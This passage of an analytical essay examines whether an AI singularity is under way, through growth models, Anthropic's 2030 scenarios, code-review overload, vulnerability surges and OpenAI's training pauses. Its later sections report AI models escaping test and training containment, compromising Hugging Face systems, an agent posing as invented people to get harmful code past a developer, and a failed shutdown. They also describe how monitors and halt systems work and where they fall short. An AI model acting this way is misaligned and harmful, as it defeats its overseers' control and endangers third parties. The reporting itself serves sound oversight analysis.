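| Spending on information goods takes a growing share as their prices fall | No | Uncertain |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No clear break |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Yes, but slowly | Probably still rising |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | No | Possible, because of data centres |
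| Computers and software make up a growing share of capital | Yes, but slowly | Very likely |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Roberts (2026) writes in *AI* that Nordhaus estimated it was about a century away, based on the trends of the time.

The tests would look somewhat more favourable today. Newsroom America reports that labour costs per unit of output fell in the third quarter at an annual rate of 0.7%. Prices across the economy rose at a rate of about 2%, so workers' share of income must have fallen, by perhaps 0.4 percentage points in three months. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that corporate profits rose by $206 billion in that quarter and $384 billion in the one before. But workers' share rises and falls with the business cycle, and a couple of quarters are too few to establish a trend.

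Most of the signs that have strengthened concern investment, and a bubble would produce them too. When companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, computers make up a larger share of capital, even if those computers later stand idle. Misjudged investment is less likely to raise productivity, so the most important entry in the table is productivity growth, which is ordinary.

### Bottleneck tasks

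A bottleneck task is one that limits the whole process because AI does not speed it up. How much such tasks hold back an economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can use more of one thing to make up for less of another. If the elasticity is below 1, tasks complement each other, like cooking and serving meals, and if it is above 1, they can largely replace each other, like trains and buses on the same route.

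Suppose AI makes half of all tasks 1,000 times more productive, the other half don't change, and the elasticity is 0.5. If every worker stays in the same kind of task, output relative to its old level is

Y = 1 / (s/a + (1 − s))

where s is the share of tasks that improve and a is how many times more productive they become. With s = 0.5 and a = 1,000, the result is 1 / (0.0005 + 0.5), or just under 2. Output only doubles, and a millionfold gain would barely change that, just as instant coding could only halve the length of a project that was half coding.

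In practice, people would move. The improved tasks would need so few workers that 97% of the workforce could do the others, and output would rise 3.8-fold. The limit would be 4 even if AI did its half instantly and for free. The elasticity matters far more than these adjustments do:

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if workers stay | Rise in output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 3.8-fold |
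| 1 | 32-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 501-fold |

If the elasticity were 2, the economy would shift towards whatever AI does well and use less of everything else. Economists who model AI often choose a value near 0.5, but estimates range from below 1 to above it. Most of these estimates come from ordinary changes in technology and wages, and nobody has observed what happens when half of all work becomes nearly free.

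Extending AI to more tasks raises output more than improving it at the tasks it already does. If 90% of tasks became 1,000 times more productive, output would rise about 10-fold even if nobody changed jobs. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note on a workshop of economists and AI experts, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) also conclude that growth probably depends more on the share of tasks that AI automates than on the gain within each one. They list energy supply, work that must be done in person, and slow-moving organisations among the bottlenecks.

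A doubling may still be a large gain. Doubling output over ten years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, more than three times the normal rate, and statisticians would see a break within a year or two. But growth would slow again once AI had finished transforming its half, so bottlenecks allow a decade of fast growth but rule out the runaway growth that "singularity" implies in its mathematical sense.

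### Quiggin and the demand for computing

As AI gets cheaper, its share of the economy can grow or shrink, depending on how much more of it people buy. The economist John Quiggin argues in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) that this response will determine whether AI transforms the whole economy or only parts of it. Economists measure the response by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. For computing, it has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant.

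Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99%. If a price falls by exactly 99% and the elasticity is 1, people buy 100 times as much and spend the same amount as before. If the elasticity is 0.8, they buy 40 times as much and their spending falls by 60%. If it is 1.2, they buy 251 times as much and spend two and a half times as much. So a small difference in elasticity determines whether the industry shrinks or takes up a growing share of the economy, which is why Quiggin writes of a knife-edge.

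If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to grow fast enough to take over the economy. If they don't, AI may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unaffected. Society would still benefit, but the companies building data centres would lose most of their investment and the boom would stop. He currently finds the second outcome a bit more plausible, citing a chart that shows AI spending levelling off, but says nobody can tell for sure.

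Use is growing. Stripe reports in its letter that the amount of text that models process through OpenRouter rose by 9% a week from January, a 17-fold increase by mid-August. OpenRouter has been gaining customers, so total demand has probably grown more slowly. Quiggin's question is about money, and these figures measure only quantity. A 17-fold increase in use would leave spending unchanged if the average price fell by 94%.

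Quiggin attached his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The publisher had posted him the book from America, and it took six weeks to arrive, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. Anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. He wrote that people who work with computers were living through a revolution that had changed transport little.

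### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Clark told the IMF that American GDP might reach about $44 trillion in 2030. The figure comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by five economists at Anthropic's research institute. They calculate what would follow from three sets of assumptions about AI. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks and divide workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as managers, programmers and office staff, and everyone else. In their model, only cognitive work is directly exposed to AI.

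The accompanying website, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, gives the dollar figures in 2025 prices. They imply that GDP would be about $33.5 trillion without AI.

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work affected | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
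| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | More than double |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, in trillions | $33.5 | $34.1 | $36.3 | $44.4 |
| Annual growth by 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Growth of 15.4% would double the economy every four and a half years. The fastest annual growth during the dot-com boom was 4.7%, in 1999. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. In that scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and wages elsewhere are almost 34% higher. Workers as a group earn about the same as without AI, so nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of capital.

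Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to these scenarios and say they are not predictions. Some reports of Clark's lecture presented them as predictions. EconoTimes, for example, called the $44 trillion an internal forecast. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) at one point says the singularity would add a total of 15.4% to GDP, but 15.4% is the growth rate. The correct total is 32.4%.

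The $44 trillion also has little to do with Clark's argument about science. In the model, faster research raises output per worker by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take time to accumulate. Nearly all the growth comes from machines doing office work and from the investment that follows.

The equations cannot produce an intelligence explosion either, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Anthropic says on its website that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model includes this only as an assumption about what AI can do by 2030. At least two of the economists who reviewed the work thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.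 The model also omits recessions, rapid progress in robotics and the demand that data centre construction creates.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. The estimate is deliberately conservative. Even if AI made that work a third more productive, output would rise by only about half a percent. The scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, so we can't tell from today's growth figures which is closest to the truth.

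### Why economists and technologists disagree

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). After ten years, the lowest forecast would make an economy 1% larger than it would otherwise be, and the highest would make it roughly 13 times as large.

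In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of this gap to bottlenecks, which economists call weak links. He cites a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones also worked on the Anthropic scenarios, the most extreme of which adds 32% by 2030. The two figures can differ this much because they depend heavily on how many tasks AI takes over and how soon.

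Technologists tend to start from what the best systems can do and ask how long it will be before they can do the rest. To them, a bottleneck is a task AI has not learned yet, and the Remote Labor Index shows how quickly that can change. Economists tend to start from the slowest parts of the economy, pointing out that with earlier technologies, building power stations, changing laws and reorganising companies took years however good the machines were. Neither approach is unreasonable, but technologists who extrapolate from mathematics may underestimate how much work is unlike it, and using electricity as a guide may lead economists to underestimate a technology that can learn new tasks by itself.

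They also look for evidence at different stages. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Anton Korinek (2026) listed the symptoms of an economic take-off. Money, chips, talent and energy flow into AI, and its abilities advance rapidly. Later, other sciences speed up, mental work loses value relative to other things, and robots begin to lower the relative value of physical work too. Rapid economic growth comes last on his list. A technologist could therefore accept that productivity growth is normal and still argue that the take-off has begun.

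The early symptoms would also appear in a boom that ended in disappointment. Investors poured money into railways and the internet before many of the companies failed, although the technologies were real. The value of mental work is a better indicator because it should fall before growth takes off, and investment alone would not lower it. If AI is replacing mental work on a large scale, freelancers' fees and new graduates' pay in occupations exposed to AI should fall relative to the wages of electricians and nurses. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence so far on starting wages in the exposed occupations as mixed.

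## Are people keeping up and still in control?

Kahn's definition of the singularity requires AI to drive change faster than people can keep up. Mathematicians already have more AI-generated proofs than they can read. For most other people, keeping up could mean reviewing what AI produces, adopting it, fixing the weaknesses it exposes, or being able to stop it. People may manage one of these and fail at another.

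### Reviewing what AI produces

The best evidence on code review comes from one software company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reads before the company accepts them. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

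Developers seem to have done more work, rather than just cutting the same work into smaller pieces, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. AI probably caused only part of the increase. After allowing for everything that affected all the developers in a given month, He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect was a rise of 46%.

The company had also grown, so the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, which left each reviewer with about twice as many changes. AI took over much of the reviewing.

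| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a person's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 code changes before the target, there were about 310 by the end. People reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the 310. They were reviewing more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

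The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise. One explanation is that people used to read a lot of code that didn't need it, and that automatic reviewers now catch most of what matters. Another is that this share is a poor measure of quality, because a company undoes a change when somebody notices a serious fault fairly soon, and if fewer people read the code, fewer may notice. He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

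Code review also teaches colleagues how a program works, and a count of reverts doesn't measure the loss of that knowledge. A team might ship good code for years while fewer and fewer of its members understand it, and notice only when the AI can't fix something that breaks.

The company therefore kept up with the volume of work by having people read less of it. That is a reasonable choice if the automatic reviewers are good enough, and managers of large organisations have never read everything their staff produce. But the company was a favourable place to try this, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. The same choice might be much riskier in a hospital or bank.

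### Adopting it

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily.

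One survey counts businesses, while Gallup's counts employees. A share of businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank with 200,000 staff, and employees may use a chatbot that their employer never bought. Gallup's larger figure also includes people who used AI only a few times all year, and fewer than one in three of the users it counted used AI daily.

Neither figure is what we would expect if AI had suddenly transformed the world. Estrada suggests that whether companies can keep pace may matter more to business than whether superintelligence arrives. Slow adoption has two possible explanations. People who say the singularity has begun have to argue that AI could already do far more for most firms, which can't reorganise fast enough to use it. Sceptics have to argue that most firms have little use for AI yet, so daily life isn't changing fast and nobody has fallen behind.

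The software company's experience supports the first reading. Its engineers had as much AI as they wanted, yet each developer's output rose by only about 12% at first and took roughly nine months of use to double. Anthropic released three major models between September 2025 and February 2026, so the tools would have changed several times while a developer spent nine months learning them. The gain in output was 44% in projects begun since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A firm that runs on 20-year-old systems might therefore be unable to adopt AI quickly even if it wanted to.

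Marcus cites evidence for the second reading, a Wall Street Journal report that large employers were planning to add staff, partly because some executives had found that AI's costs and limitations required it. If managers try a tool and decide that people do the job better, they haven't failed to keep up. McKinsey's flat figure for effects on profit would also fit this reading, though it would fit a delay too.

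If firms are falling behind, early adopters should pull away from their competitors, and the others should follow once they have replaced their old systems. If AI is of limited use to firms, early adopters should gain little and adoption should level off. The Census figures are still rising gradually, which doesn't yet favour either explanation.

Governments may have more trouble keeping up than firms. Axios reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, thinks AI is advancing too fast for governments, markets and courts to absorb. A firm that adapts too slowly loses customers to one that adapts faster, but a country's court system has no competitor to replace it.

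### Repairing what it exposes

People who choose not to use AI still have to deal with what others do with it. For example, AI systems are now very good at finding flaws in software. An attacker may soon find the same flaw as a friendly researcher, so companies have to install patches (software fixes) quickly.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. In October there were 17,049, or 550 a day, nearly four times as many as in October 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, the company that keeps the count, says there is "no denying" that AI is behind most of the increase. But the official records don't show who or what found each vulnerability, so nobody can calculate AI's share from them.

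The number of flaws marked for urgent patching, because attackers are using them or probably will, has not grown much. This suggests that the danger has grown less than the total number of flaws. Attackers are gradually getting faster. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

In the middle of November, several large American systems failed within six days.

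| System | What happened | Stated cause | Did Senator Mark Warner's office link it to patches for AI-found flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Down for almost 24 hours | A bug in a July update | No |
| Air traffic | All flights grounded for over four hours | A contractor replacing copper cables with fibre | No |
| Large banks | Customers could not reach their money | A "technical issue", according to Chase | Yes |
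| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified internal network down | Routine maintenance | Yes |
| Apple's iCloud | Down | A faulty internal update | No |

The nationwide halt to air traffic was the longest since 11 September 2001, and airlines cancelled more than 9,100 flights that Friday. Many people suspected an attack. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the failures were connected. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) lists some cyber incidents among that month's disruptions but identifies no common campaign behind them.

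AI's part in the bank and NSA failures was indirect. A spokesperson for Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, blamed botched patches, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). The Washington Sun reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". The NSA's public explanation fits this, since patching is a kind of maintenance. But the evidence is second-hand and covers only two of the five failures in the table.

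A surge in patches could cause such failures. Suppose a bank's engineers can test 40 patches a week and receive 30. If the number quadruples to 120, they can add 80 to the backlog each week, which leaves the bank open to attack, or spend a third as long testing each one, which makes a bad patch more likely to get through. The bank can also hire people, as Bank of America did when it took on 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

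Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the outages were "a failure of implementation". An AI system may find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else the fix will break, and the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks companies are going through a necessary phase. He expects discoveries of flaws to peak and then decline as engineers repair the underlying problems, and compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs rather than letting it collapse.

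Steinhauer's forecast depends on where the flaws come from. Old software contains a limited number of them, and AI could help people find and fix them all. But developers are writing new code faster, and people review a smaller share of it. If the new code has as many flaws per line as the old, the supply of flaws will grow as developers write more. If people find fewer new flaws during 2027, even as AI gets better at finding them, that would be good evidence that Steinhauer is right.

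For now, this is the best example outside mathematics of people struggling to keep pace with AI. In one respect it is stronger than the mathematical example, because falling behind here can harm people, whereas nobody is harmed if a proof goes unread for a year.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with their safeguards reduced so that the test would measure everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

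Quiroz-Gutierrez cites the breach as a reason to think Altman might have a point about the singularity, and Musk repeated his own claim under a post that mentioned the breach. Neither man's statement spells out the argument, but the implied argument is that OpenAI knows these models better than anyone, and they still did something it had not foreseen and had tried to prevent. If the makers can't predict what a technology will do in their own laboratory, other people have little hope of following it. Altman said he "felt very viscerally" about the breach.

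Brian Jackson replied that the agent had no goals of its own and that OpenAI could still shut it down. Marcus adds that a person at OpenAI started the test, and that the agent would not have spread if the company had used a physical firewall or left its ordinary filters on. He calls it a drill and thinks a system given such a head start is poorly controlled, which is nothing new, but not uncontrollable.

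Riemer and Peter blame the company for "a gross failure of security governance". They object to saying that the agent went rogue, because that excuses the engineers who built a weak enclosure.

The critics are right that the breach doesn't show a machine with its own purposes. But people can also fall behind through failures of governance. The breach may be OpenAI's fault and still be part of a wider problem. The important question is whether OpenAI made one careless mistake or whether models are improving faster than companies can contain them.

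Other incidents suggest it was more than one mistake. Axios mentions several cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during tests. In an unusually permissive test that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August, one of Anthropic's agents posed as several invented people to try to get harmful code past a real developer. No known harm resulted. The safeguard was the developer's approval, and a reviewer who has twice the usual load and is used to approving changes without comment would presumably be easier to fool.

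The incident on 20 September is the hardest to reconcile with Marcus's argument. An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment, after the company had spent the summer strengthening its defences. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were insufficient. This time the model was in training, not in a deliberate test of its hacking skills, so the incident can't be described as "a drill".

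### Pauses and halt systems

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the breach and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Fortune (2026) reports that those rules had committed OpenAI to pausing at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

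The second pause followed the September incident and lasted until 1 October. It covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models.

OpenAI used the first pause to extend its monitoring. Simple detectors now check a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

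In September, OpenAI's monitoring system detected a problem in a training run, but the automatic shutdown that should have ended the run failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the system flagged the problem within 15 minutes and that the model then ran for another two and a half hours, five times as long as staff were supposed to have. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the shutdown failure.

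OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A faster stop matters more as companies run more agents. A team of 10,000 agents, like the one that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, does 25,000 hours of work in two and a half hours and about 97 in 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, though, and somebody first has to notice the problem and decide to give that order. If that takes the full hour that the August rules allow, the agents will have done 10,000 hours of work by then. OpenAI has removed the human decision in one case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. That is a sensible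 response to September's failure, but it means people are relying more on machines to keep control. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

Such monitoring also has a weakness that more computing power may not fix. It relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

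### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic did not pause in August. The Next Web reports that the company cited a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. As of July 2026, the report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) as low.

METR examined that argument in October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable of such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples Anthropic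 withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is more worrying than a disagreement about the level of risk would be. By METR's account, people were still in control in July mainly because models weren't able to do much harm. Models that people can contain may stay safe as they improve, but protection that depends on weak abilities won't last. It shrinks with each new model, and the time horizons METR measures double every few months.

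Outside evaluators are getting more access to AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It also proposes to publish measurements of how well people oversee its agents. Until several companies publish such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether oversight is improving or getting worse.

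### The proposed limits

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a series of limits and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Four months earlier, Altman had said that the singularity was here. The two positions are compatible if he meant a singularity that people can still steer.

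A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki has proposed perplexity. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each fragment that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N fragments that actually came, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gave one fragment a probability of ½ and the next ⅛, its perplexity over the two would be 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on improvement would be a minimum perplexity.

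One advantage of the measure is that it captures the effect of better methods as well as more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought it a much better basis than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. OpenAI published its own figures, which help its competitors judge where it stands.

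Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees with the aim and thinks the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks to using perplexity as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write software and solve scientific problems. Companies could easily game it. And a limit on the first stage of training would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

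Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best ones did, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that this result transfers neatly to the leading companies, but if it did, a year's progress would take them about 23 months under a fixed limit. Progress might slow less than that, because companies would move their researchers and chips to methods the limit didn't cover.

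Altman and Brockman want to limit how far models exceed people, and perplexity doesn't measure that either. Language models have predicted text better than people for years, including models that could barely do arithmetic. The companies would still have to judge which level of perplexity corresponds to which dangerous ability, and they could be wrong.

### Does the ability to pause refute the claim?

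OpenAI paused its own training twice, and the models did not prevent it. This refutes the strongest version of the claim, in which AI has escaped human control. Marcus thinks greed is the main reason people don't shut the technology off altogether.

The pauses are evidence that people are still in control, but they don't refute Kahn's version, because people who can stop may still not be keeping up. OpenAI stopped because its safeguards had fallen behind its models, then found in September that the first round of repairs had not been enough. That is evidence that at least one leading company had not been keeping up.

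Each pause also affected only part of one company's work. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, its researchers moved most of the computing power to other models. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came out between the two pauses, and the 722 mathematical papers followed five days after the second. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some releases, but "neither is stopping". This is the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis described at Stanford. Shared limits are meant to solve it, but so far they have only been proposed.

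Even a general halt to training would not let everyone catch up. Models already released would go on writing code, proving theorems and finding flaws at the same rate, and anyone who had downloaded a model's weights could keep running it. A halt would give OpenAI's engineers time to build better enclosures, because their problem comes from the next model. The bank's engineers and the mathematicians would still have their backlogs, which would shrink only if people used the existing models less or found faster ways to check the models' output.
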